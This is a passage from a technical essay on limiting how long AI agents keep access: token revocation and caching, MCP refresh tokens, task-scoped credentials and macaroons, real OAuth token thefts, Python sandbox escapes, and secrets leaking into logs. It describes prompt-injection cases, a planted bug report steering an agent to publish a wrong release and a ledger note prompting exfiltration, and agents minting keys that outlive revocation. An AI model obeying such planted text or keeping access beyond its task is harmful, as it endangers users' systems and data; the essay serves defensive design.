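Suppose the release program gets five-minute access tokens and a refresh token that lasts until midnight. The access token expires at 10:05, but the program can keep replacing it until midnight. A token requested just before midnight works until 00:05, so the leftover window is 14 hours and 1 minute. To calculate the window, a reviewer has to include every credential the program can still obtain without new permission.

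### Asking the issuer to cancel a token

Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu (2013), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation*, define a standard way for a client to cancel a token it no longer needs:

1. The client sends the token to the authorization server, along with its own credentials if it has any.
2. The authorization server checks that it issued the token to this client.
3. It invalidates the token, and sometimes related tokens too.
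4. It replies with the status code 200, which means success.

The standard requires authorization servers to let clients revoke refresh tokens, but only recommends that they do the same for access tokens. When a client revokes a refresh token, a server that can revoke access tokens should also revoke those that came from the same grant. When a client revokes an access token, the server may leave the refresh token working. A release program that revoked only its access token at 10:04 might therefore be able to get another one at 10:05.

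A 200 reply to a revocation request can be misleading, because the server also returns 200 for a token that was already invalid. If the client sent an out-of-date token by mistake, it could get a 200 while its current token still worked. A 503 reply means that the client must assume the token still exists and may try again later.

Step 2 also determines who can end the access. An MCP host can't revoke a token that the issuer gave to the server, so it has to request that the server revoke it. *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposes a message that lets a security tool or an outside login system request that all of a user's tokens be revoked. That would be useful after a theft, but it is far too broad for the end of one task, since the user would have to log in again everywhere.

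### Why a service may accept a revoked token

Whether revocation works immediately depends on how the service checks tokens. Lodderstedt and colleagues describe two designs. In the first, the token is just a reference to a record at the authorization server, and the service looks up that record whenever a client presents the token. Once the authorization server cancels the record, the next lookup fails.

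In the second design, the token is self-contained. It includes the user's identity, the permitted operations and the expiry time, all signed by the authorization server with a secret key. The release service checks the signature with the matching public key and compares the expiry time with its own clock. It doesn't need to contact the authorization server, so it doesn't detect a revocation. The signature is still valid at 10:30, and unless the two systems share revocations some other way, the service will accept the token until 11:00. The leftover window is then 56 minutes, even though someone revoked the token on time.

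Many services fall between these designs because they look up a token once and reuse the answer for a while. Suppose the release service looks up the token at 10:03 and caches the answer "valid" for ten minutes. The program revokes the token at 10:04, but the service keeps accepting it until 10:13, nine minutes later. Such a cache can delay revocation by at most its own duration. Even without a deliberate cache, a revocation may take time to reach every server, and Lodderstedt and colleagues want implementers to minimise that delay.

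The window also leaves out work that the service accepted earlier, such as the scheduled actions that Zhu and Wang tested. Their protocol requests evidence from each provider that no further action can depend on the old permission. It returns "quiescent" only if every known path is closed. If a provider doesn't respond, the result stays "indeterminate", however long the wait. The proofs cover only services and paths registered with the system, so they would miss a forgotten integration.

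### What MCP recommends, and why agents want longer access

In the July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), *Authorization Security Considerations* recommends short-lived access tokens to limit the harm if one leaks, but it doesn't specify a lifetime in minutes. It also requires authorization servers to rotate refresh tokens for public clients, which are programs such as desktop applications that can't reliably keep a secret. Each use of a refresh token then produces a new one and invalidates the old one. This makes a stolen copy less useful, but it doesn't shorten leftover access, because the legitimate client always has the newest token.

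The same version makes it easier for clients to get refresh tokens. Dawson (2026), in *OIDC-Flavored Refresh Token Guidance*, observed that major clients, including Cursor, Claude and VS Code, weren't explicitly asking for them, and that some authorization servers issue them only on request. Users probably had to log in repeatedly as a result. Under the new guidance, a client may request "offline access" if the authorization server offers it. Dawson rejected the simpler rule of always issuing refresh tokens because some clients can't store them safely.

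Agents make this conflict worse because they may keep working long after the user's last message, as Tabata notes in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (2026). A five-minute token lasts long enough to publish version 2.4.0, but if an agent spends six hours testing that version on different machines, some component has to supply it with 72 tokens.

Permissions can also accumulate. When an MCP client lacks a permission, it uses step-up authorization to request a new token that covers both the scopes it has already requested and the ones it now needs. This is meant to preserve permissions that other operations need, but the procedure only adds scopes. Suppose an agent publishes a release in the morning and needs permission to edit the project's website in the afternoon. The client would then request both permissions. Unless the client's developer writes code to drop the publishing scope, the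 afternoon token can renew the morning's publishing access, even if the token is short-lived.

### Credentials for one task

Several proposals tie the credential to the task instead. Silverlock's Agent Access Model has a broker issue a credential when a task starts, with limits from a template a person has already approved. The agent can't negotiate wider limits while it runs. The program can renew the credential, but not past the task's maximum lifetime.

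Silverlock's example is a nightly agent that compares a payment processor's report with a company's ledgers, under a ten-minute limit. Some of its permissions end earlier. Once the agent has fetched the report, the system removes its access to the processor and to vendor support before the model receives the data. If a planted note in a ledger then leads the agent to try to send account history to vendor support, the system refuses. This is a worked example, not an experiment, but it illustrates how a permission can be left over from one step while the rest of the task is still going on.

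The rule that each credential expires no later than its task is hard to apply literally, because nobody knows at 10:00 that the release will finish at 10:04. Silverlock's design helps because each credential, unlike a bearer token, works only with a secret key held by the harness, the program that runs the model's tool calls. The harness must use that key to sign a proof for every request. If the harness deletes the variable holding its only copy of the key at 10:04, the credential becomes useless at once, even if the service would have accepted it until 10:10.

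An agent that works every night needs a permission that lasts for months, but it doesn't need a working credential all that time. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) separates the two. The owner grants a standing delegation, which lets the software create a short-lived task delegation for each cycle after fetching the current policy. The standing delegation can't itself be used to act on any outside system. If the owner withdraws it on Tuesday afternoon, the software can't create a task delegation for Tuesday night.

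Transaction tokens cover a single request rather than a whole task. API Evangelist's *Transaction Tokens* describes them as short-lived, signed tokens in a draft standard from the OAuth working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). When a request arrives at the edge of a company's systems, the company exchanges the access token for a transaction token and passes that from one internal service to the next. Each service can then check who made the original request and why. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) adds a field that identifies the agent separately from the person it acts for. That draft was due to expire on 23 November 2026 and its intended status is informational, so it isn't a settled standard. Transaction tokens keep internal services from holding a powerful token, but they don't shorten the time during which the original access token is accepted at the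 edge. As long as that access token works, a new request can produce a new transaction token.

#### Tokens that the holder can narrow

With most tokens, a program that wants a narrower one has to ask the issuer. Macaroons, a format that researchers at Google introduced in 2014, let the holder do it alone. A macaroon consists of an identifier, a list of conditions called caveats, and a signature. The release service starts with a secret key K, and each caveat produces a new signature from the previous one:

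```text
s0 = HMAC(K,  "release-agent")
s1 = HMAC(s0, "version = 2.4.0")
s2 = HMAC(s1, "time before 10:05")
```

HMAC turns a key and a message into a short code, from which nobody can feasibly work out the key. The service gives the main program the identifier and s0. The main program adds the two caveats and gives `publish` the result, with s2 as its only signature. When `publish` presents it, the service recalculates the chain from K and checks that both caveats are true. To remove the time limit, someone would need s1, which they can't get from s2. But the main program still has s0, so it has to keep that signature away from the agent.

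*Intelligent AI Delegation* recommends that an agent give a sub-agent only the permissions its sub-task strictly needs, and the agent can do this by adding another caveat to a macaroon. A caveat can also require recent confirmation from a separate system. If the host confirmed every minute that the release task was still open and stopped confirming at 10:04, the macaroon would work for at most one more minute.

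These designs give the decision about the end of the task to different people and programs:

| Credential | Who decides when access ends | What could still work after 10:04 |
|---|---|---|
| Silverlock's task credential | the template's author sets the latest time, and the harness can stop earlier | nothing, if the harness destroys the key |
| Task delegation under a standing one | the software that runs each cycle, within limits set by the owner | the current cycle's delegation, until it expires |
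| Transaction token | nobody, since it covers a single request | new transaction tokens, while the access token lasts |
| Macaroon with a time limit | whoever adds the caveat | the macaroon, until the chosen time |
| Macaroon that needs confirmation | the system that confirms the task is open | the macaroon, until the last confirmation expires |

### What short lifetimes cost

A token that expires mid-task can leave things in a worse state than if the agent had never started. If the agent uploads a draft of version 2.4.0 and its token expires before it can publish the draft, someone has to publish or delete it. The agent can't delete the draft itself, because that also requires a valid token.

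Renewal avoids this, but someone or something has to approve it. A person asked to approve all 72 tokens in the six-hour test run would soon do so by reflex. In the Agent Access Model, a person approves the template in advance, and the system asks again only for unusually risky actions.

Short lifetimes also make every agent dependent on the issuer. Suppose the authorization server is down for ten minutes, and agents renew their tokens only when they expire, at times spread evenly over the hour. About one in six agents would lose access during the outage if tokens lasted an hour, and all of them would if tokens lasted five minutes. Renewing halfway through the lifetime would protect every agent with a one-hour token, since each would have at least thirty minutes left when the outage began, but every agent with a five-minute token would still lose access.

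In return, a short token is safer if the host crashes. Suppose the host crashes at 10:02, before sending a revocation due at 10:04. A one-hour token keeps working until 11:00, but a five-minute token that the host has to renew expires at 10:05 without being revoked. If the host renews the token at each expiry, the token can outlast the task by at most one token lifetime, and by about half that on average if tasks end at random moments. This works only if the program renewing the token stops when the task does, unlike the forgotten timer that kept calling `renew`.

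Some services offer only long-lived keys, but a custodian can hold the key for the agent. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes a custodian that checks whether the agent's permission covers an operation and then carries it out itself, so the agent never receives the credential. The custodian is like a caretaker that runs as a separate service. The key remains valid after 10:04, but the agent can't use it once the custodian refuses. The key could still leak from the custodian, which is an attractive target because it may hold keys for many agents.

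### How many MCP servers rely on static keys

Astrix's 53% figure comes from a language model that read the README files (introductory instructions) of 5,205 GitHub repositories and classified the credentials they mentioned. It found OAuth in 8.5% of servers and couldn't identify the type in 26.4%. Static credentials made up roughly 86% of the cases where it identified a credential type.

The study is reasonable evidence that static keys are common in open-source servers, but the exact percentage is less reliable. About 30% of the repositories did not contain real MCP servers, so the sample was smaller than the headline figure of 5,200. Astrix also sells products that manage such credentials. More importantly, a README file shows what kind of credential a server accepts, not how long anyone's key lasts. Astrix calls the keys long-lived, which is probably right for most of them, but it didn't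 measure their lifetimes.

Measurements of running servers instead cover how clients log in. Among the live remote servers in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, 29% used a static token or key and 30% used OAuth. So about half of the servers that checked credentials relied on static ones. *Exposed by Design* (2026) found much less OAuth in a smaller sample, where 380 of 414 servers lacked it. Some static tokens in that sample were predictable or empty.

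A client's login to an MCP server doesn't reveal which credentials the server uses to reach other services. The first of these studies examined 119 servers with OAuth more closely and found that 81 also obtained access to an outside service on the user's behalf. That second credential has its own expiry time. None of the three studies measured how long credentials stay valid after a task ends.

### Two thefts of long-lived grants

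In August 2025, attackers used OAuth tokens stolen from Drift, Salesloft's AI chat product for sales teams, to get into Salesforce accounts. Companies that used Drift had connected it to these accounts, where they keep their customer records. According to Forrester's *The Abyss Of The Salesloft-Salesforce Breach May Reach The Challenger Deep*, the attackers got into Salesloft's GitHub account in March, then into Drift's cloud systems, where they took the tokens. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the attackers exported large amounts of data from 8 August until at least 18 August and searched it for passwords and cloud access keys. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens.

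The attackers broke in and copied the tokens, so a company that used Drift every day was as exposed as one that had forgotten about it. Leftover access didn't cause the theft, but it seems to have added at least one victim. In *Salesloft Drift Incident*, the security company SpyCloud describes itself as a former customer of Salesloft and Drift, yet it had to cut off a token that still connected Drift to its Salesforce account. SpyCloud doesn't say when it stopped being a customer. If it stopped before August, the token was no longer needed, and revoking it when SpyCloud left would have kept the attackers out of its records.

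The other case involves a product built around agents, an office suite that Context.ai released in June 2025. Its agents could act in a user's other applications. At least one employee of the hosting company Vercel signed up with a work account and chose "Allow All" permissions, according to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026). In March 2026 an attacker got into Context.ai's cloud systems, probably copied some users' OAuth tokens, and appears to have used one to enter Vercel's Google Workspace. Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026) describes how the attacker then reached Vercel's internal systems and read environment variables from a limited number of customers' projects. Those variables often contain credentials for other services.

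Here too, the attacker stole a working token, and no agent misused its own tools. It is unclear whether the grant was left over. Push Security, which sells protection against such attacks, suspects that the employee had tried the suite once and forgotten it. That is plausible, since Vercel wasn't a Context.ai customer, but Context.ai's statement doesn't mention when the employee last used the suite.

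After detecting the break-in, Context.ai shut down the cloud systems behind the product. This resembles deleting `publish` from the tool list. The shutdown stops the product from using its tokens, but Google decides whether to accept a token that someone has already copied.

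## What lexical scoping cannot contain

The attackers in both of these thefts took tokens from a company's cloud systems, so it made no difference which functions in the program held them. Lexical scoping, the rule that code finds a variable by its place in the program text, keeps the name `token` inside `start_task`. It protects the token itself only if the confinement argument's premises hold, namely that code cannot forge references or read a function's variables from outside, and that there is no ambient authority.

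Agent software often breaks these premises. Even when they all hold, an agent can create new permissions that outlast the original one, or misuse a permission it still needs.

### Variables that other code can read

Suppose an agent writes Python code to analyse bug reports, and the program runs that code in the same process as `publish`. The code can then read the release token captured by `publish`, because Python hides captured variables from outside code only by convention. Each cell in a function's `__closure__` has an attribute, `cell_contents`, that gives the captured value, according to Nexedi's copy of the Python documentation. Debuggers and testing tools need this kind of access, called introspection.

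An agent that can only choose tools from a list can't inspect `publish` this way. The danger arises when the process also runs code that the model or a stranger wrote.

Python once came with modules for running untrusted code. The Python documentation's *Restricted Execution* describes a trusted supervisor that runs such code in a "padded cell" and controls its access to the system. Python's creator, Guido van Rossum, disabled the modules in 2003. In *Deleting rexec.py and Bastion.py* (2003), he cited serious security problems, the worst of which began with Python 2.2, and a lack of resources to fix them.

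A later project, pysandbox, hid dangerous attributes from untrusted code inside an ordinary Python interpreter. Its developer worked on it for three years, blocking another language feature each time someone found a way out. *The pysandbox project is broken* (Stinner, 2013) explains why the project ended. A few weeks earlier, participants in a security challenge had found two more ways out in less than a day.

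Stinner concluded that the design was wrong. Python has too many introspection features, and functions that seem unrelated to files can reveal what a file contains. One bug anywhere in the interpreter is enough for an escape, so a reviewer would have to check all of it, including more than 126,000 lines of C in just two directories. The protections also made pysandbox impractical. Code inside it couldn't delete an entry from a dictionary, and the main program couldn't pass that code arbitrary objects, so lending it a tool like `publish` would have been difficult.

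Stinner recommends putting the whole Python process inside an external sandbox. The agent's code would run in one process while `publish` and its token stayed in another, and only messages such as "publish 2.4.0" would pass between them. PyPy, an alternative implementation of Python, has a version of this in which the sandboxed process makes no system calls and instead sends each request to a second process. Running several interpreters inside one process isn't a substitute, because, as a participant in the forum thread *Extending subinterpreters with sandboxing capabilities* points out, each one has the full power of the Python runtime.

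Some agent software still restricts Python code from within Python itself. Hugging Face's smolagents, a library for agents that write code, has a local executor that limits which modules and built-in functions the code can use. Its developers warn in *Python code executors* that the local executor "is not a security sandbox" and recommend a remote executor for untrusted code. The warning seems justified, since NVD's *CVE-2025-5120 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, records a flaw in version 1.14.0 that let attackers escape the restrictions and run their own code.

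*CVE-2026-49444* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, describes another escape, in the workflow tool n8n. The attacker's code could run freely in the container (an isolated environment) where n8n executes such tasks. The harm it could do would depend largely on which credentials and networks were available in that container.

#### Hardened JavaScript

JavaScript is a better starting point because it has no equivalent of `cell_contents`. It has other leaks, but Endo uses Hardened JavaScript, a restricted form of the language that closes many of them.

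Agoric's guide *Hardened JavaScript* illustrates lexical scoping with a function, `makeCounter`, that creates a variable `count` and returns one function to increase it and another to decrease it. No other code can reach `count`. Ordinary JavaScript can weaken this protection through the `caller` property, which lets a function see which function called it. Hardened JavaScript always runs in strict mode, which removes that access.

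A function can still leak a hidden variable by passing its value to a method that other code has replaced. All JavaScript arrays share one set of methods, and any code can normally replace them. In the guide's example, a function uses the array method `includes` to check a new password against old ones. If other code has replaced `includes`, the replacement receives the password. Hardened JavaScript prevents this with `lockdown()`, which freezes the shared built-in objects.

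Hardened JavaScript also removes ambient authority by running code in compartments, each with its own global variables. A compartment has no access to the network, files or the current time unless the main program grants it. This is easier to arrange than in Python because JavaScript itself has no functions for files or networks. Browsers and Node.js add them, so a compartment can leave them out.

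A third function, `harden`, freezes an object's methods so that a recipient can't replace them, but the variables those methods have captured can still change. The counter can still go up, and a caretaker's `revoke` function can still clear `target`.

*SES*, the documentation for the software that implements these rules, lists their limits. Code in a compartment can run forever or use unlimited memory. The guarantees also depend on the JavaScript engine, any attached debugger and all the code that ran before `lockdown()`. Stinner's objection to trusting a huge interpreter therefore applies here too, although browser makers maintain JavaScript engines to withstand hostile websites. Two security reviews in mid-2021 found no critical flaws, which is encouraging but is weak evidence about later changes.

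### Credentials that every handler can reach

Hiding `token` in a closure achieves little if the same token is also in the process environment, where local MCP servers ordinarily get their credentials. Every handler in the server can read it there, which breaks the premise that there is no ambient authority.

Environment variables also spread to other programs. When a handler starts one, such as `git`, the new process normally gets a copy of the whole environment. If the main program later deletes the token from its own environment, the copy remains until the other process exits. A developer can prevent this by passing each new process only the variables it needs, using the `env` argument of Python's `subprocess` functions, for example.

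Files have the same problem on a larger scale, since any program running under a user's account can usually read that user's files. The open-source agent OpenClaw, previously called Clawdbot and MoltBot, is a well-documented example. According to OX Security, it can send emails, manage calendars, run commands and use almost any online service for which its user supplies a key. OX Security's *One Step Away From a Massive Data Breach* reports that the agent stored those keys as readable text in a folder called `.clawdbot`. Keys that users had deleted from OpenClaw could remain in backup files, and they still worked unless the user had also cancelled them with the service.

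Users extend OpenClaw with add-ons called skills. Auth0's *OpenClaw's Credential Problem Is Not a Secrets Problem* explains that every skill reads the same key file, so a calendar skill can use the GitHub token. SC Media reports that Koi Security audited all 2,857 skills then on OpenClaw's marketplace, found 341 malicious ones (about 12%), and linked 335 of those to a single campaign. Auth0 identifies the key file as that campaign's main target.

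Encrypting the file of API keys would help against a thief who copies it from the disk. But if OpenClaw decrypts the keys for every skill, a malicious skill gets them too. Auth0 sells a competing approach, but Unit 42, a security research group, also blames the lack of isolation between a skill's code and the agent's authority. OpenClaw has since added commands for moving keys out of plain text, according to *How to Stop Storing OpenClaw API Keys in Plaintext*. One of the new locations is environment variables, which are also ambient authority.

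The fitting remedy is to give each handler its own process and operating-system account, and only the credentials it needs. Auth0 instead keeps the long-lived credentials in a central store and issues short-lived tokens, each for a single service. It also restricts where a token can go, so a Gmail token works only for requests to Google's servers. With either approach, a malicious calendar skill could still misuse the calendar.

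### Secrets that become text

Suppose the upload fails at 10:03, and the library that `publish` uses puts the whole request, including the header with the token, in an error message. The program adds the message to the conversation as the tool's result. The token is now in the text the model reads, and probably in the saved conversation and a log. If the agent keeps notes for later conversations, the token may be in those too.

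Lexical scoping limits where code can use the name `token`, but it doesn't restrict copies of the token's value, such as one in a log. The premise that code can't forge references doesn't cover these copies either, because a bearer token is a plain string that works for any code that has it.

Copies of the token can also outlast the program. If the main program called `end_release()`, deleted `publish` and exited at 10:04, the saved conversation would still contain the token. Reopening that conversation at 10:30 would give the model the token again. With a general tool for sending web requests, the agent could then publish without calling `publish`. Tenable reports that OpenClaw saved the agent's memories in plain-text files, along with authentication tokens and user profiles.

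Preventing the first copy is easiest. `publish` could catch the error and return its own short message, such as "the upload failed", with a status code that contains nothing secret. A server can also replace known secrets with asterisks before any text leaves it. Filtering is a useful second defence, but a simple search for the token would miss it if a library had split it across two lines or encoded it differently. TACIT's wrappers give classified files similar protection, except against leaks through timing.

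Once a token has leaked, a developer can't count on finding every copy. The 2025 Model Context Protocol specification warns that requests made with a stolen token, including one taken from a cache or a log, appear legitimate to the service. The reliable remedy is to revoke the token at the service. A credential tied to a secret key, like Silverlock's, is safer because a copy can't be used without the key.

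### Permissions created during the task

At 10:02 the agent decides to test whether version 2.4.0 installs correctly. It uses its release token to create a second key for the test, and the service gives that key no expiry date. At 10:04 the main program revokes the original token, but the second key still works unless the service links the two.

An agent can do something similar by scheduling a nightly job, adding an account to a project, or registering an address where a service will send updates. Each of these can be a sensible step in the task, but the agent or a later program may still benefit from it months after the task ends.

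All three premises still hold when this failure happens. The confinement argument is about references inside one program, but the new key is a record at an outside service. A caretaker around `publish` has no control over that key. Scala's capture checking would normally let the key leave its block, because the key is ordinary text.

The leftover window for the whole task is therefore the longest window of any credential that came out of it. If credential i expires at Eᵢ and someone revokes it at Rᵢ, and the task ends at T, then

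leftover window = maxᵢ max(0, min(Eᵢ, Rᵢ) − T)

Here the original token adds nothing to the window, but the test key never expires and nobody has revoked it, so the window has no limit.

The Model Context Protocol's step-up authorization, which adds new scopes to a client's existing ones, can cause a milder version of the problem. The procedure in the 2025 specification doesn't include revoking the earlier token. A program that stored only the earlier token could revoke it and leave the broader one working.

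The simplest remedy is to issue a release token that can't create keys or schedule jobs. If the task requires a new key, the program can record the key when it creates it and delete it at the end:

```python
from contextlib import ExitStack

with ExitStack() as cleanup:
    def create_test_key():
        key = service.create_key(expires_in=600)
        cleanup.callback(service.delete_key, key.id)
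        return key.id
    tools["create_test_key"] = create_test_key
    cleanup.callback(tools.pop, "create_test_key")
    run_agent("Publish version 2.4.0")
```

`ExitStack`, a context manager from Python's standard library, keeps a list of functions to call when its block ends. `service` stands for a library that manages keys. Each time the agent creates a key, the handler adds a call to delete it, and the model receives only the key's identifier. When the agent finishes, Python makes the calls in reverse order, deleting the keys and then removing the tool. The keys also expire after ten minutes, in case the program crashes before the block ends.

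This works only for keys that the agent creates through this handler. If the agent can also run shell commands, it might create a key that the program never records. It would be more reliable for the service to record which credential created each new one and cancel the new ones along with the original, as some OAuth servers do when a client revokes a refresh token.

Cancelling everything would be wrong if the user had asked for a nightly job. The program could ask the user to approve such a job as a separate permission with its own expiry date, and cancel whatever nobody approved.

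### Misuse while the access is still valid

Revoking an agent's credential at 10:04 can't prevent a bad release at 10:03. While the agent is still working on its task, someone else can influence it to do harm with a credential it is supposed to have. Security researchers call a program in this position a confused deputy.

The term "confused deputy" comes from an incident at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes a compiler, a program that translates source code, in a directory called SYSX. The compiler collected statistics in a file there, so the operators gave it permission to write to any file in that directory. Users could also name a file for the compiler's debugging information. One user named the company's billing file, which was also in SYSX. The user had no permission to change that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote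 the billing records with debugging information.

Checking the output file's name wouldn't have been a good solution. Users had legitimate reasons to send output to other directories, and some might have had proper access to SYSX itself. Blocking only the billing file would have left other sensitive files unprotected. The code was also correct when its author wrote it and became unsafe only when the operators gave the compiler its extra permission.

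Hardy argues that the compiler's basic problem was having two sources of authority, its own permission and the user's, and no way to indicate which one it was using. Tymshare added a system call for choosing between them, but some programs soon needed more than two sources of authority. The rules for opening a file eventually contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

With capabilities, the compiler would hold a reference to the statistics file, and the user would pass it a reference to the file for debugging output. A user who couldn't write to the billing file would have no writable reference to it to pass. UT Austin's lecture *The Confused Deputy* gives a modern version in which the program that launches the compiler opens the debug file and passes the open file to the compiler. The shell does the same for `cat`.

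#### Agents as deputies

An agent that reads the malicious bug report at 10:02, while it still needs `publish`, is in the same position as the compiler. If it follows the report's instruction to publish version 2.4.1, the release service receives a valid request. Semgrep expects agents to multiply confused deputies "at superhuman rates".

Capabilities help here because text can't carry an object reference, so the bug report can't give the agent any permission it lacks. An agent that has only `publish_2_4_0` still can't publish 2.4.1.

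Capabilities help less with the permissions the agent already has. A programmer could write Hardy's compiler to send statistics to one reference and debugging output to the other. A language model has no equivalent code. It chooses a tool after reading the user's request and the bug report together, and nothing in the resulting tool call shows which of them led to it.

Rajani, Garg and Rezk proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that capabilities can't prevent all confused deputy attacks, even in a very small programming language. Capabilities stop the attacker from passing the deputy a reference that the attacker isn't allowed to hold, as in Hardy's case. But an attacker can also influence the deputy without passing a reference. For example, a compiler might hold references to two files of its own and use a number from the user to choose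 between them. Restrictions on programs can rule this out, but the researchers found them too strict for almost any practical use.

As an alternative, Rajani and colleagues propose tracking provenance, or recording whose input affected each value. The simpler version follows values as the program copies and combines them. The full version also tracks inputs that affected which instructions ran. Both prevent confused deputy attacks in their model, and the full version doesn't need the restrictions on programs.

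The full version is hard to apply to a language model because any text the model has read might affect what it produces next. A cautious system would have to treat every tool call after 10:02 as influenced by the bug report. It could ask the user before publishing, or have a model choose the actions before any model reads the report.

Another remedy is to limit what the tools can do, whatever the model has read. In *Agent Safety is a Box*, Brooker recommends enforcing such limits outside the agent, at a gateway that all its tool calls must pass through. If the gateway allows one refund per order and never more than the purchase price, no hidden instruction can make the agent refund more than that. An attacker could still get an undeserved refund within those limits. Brooker also notes that the tools behind the gateway mustn't be confused deputies themselves. He works on a product of this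 kind at Amazon Web Services, but the reasoning doesn't depend on the product.

### Why scoping is still worth having

Lexical scoping is still a useful security measure despite the many ways around it, because a lot of harm comes from mistakes rather than attacks, and scoping is good at preventing that kind of harm. *Hardened JavaScript* gives the example of two guards who count the people in a room. The guard at the entrance gets only the function that increases the count, and the guard at the exit gets only the one that decreases it. A bug in the entrance guard's code might count someone twice, but it can't lower the count. Likewise, a programmer who makes a mistake in `notes_title` may produce a bad title, but is very unlikely to publish a release.

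Scoping also makes a review more manageable. If the program keeps its token in a closure and nowhere else, a reviewer can start with `publish` and the functions it calls, then check a short list of other routes:

| Route | Where to look |
|---|---|
| Reading a closure from outside | any code from a model or a stranger that runs in the same process |
| Ambient authority | environment variables, readable files and the processes that handlers start |
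| Copies | error messages, logs, saved conversations, memories and backups |
| New permissions | the service's own list of keys, accounts and scheduled jobs |
| Misuse during the task | untrusted text that the model reads while it can call `publish` |

If the token were in the process environment instead, the reviewer would have to read every handler in the server, and every program those handlers start, to rule out even an accidental leak.
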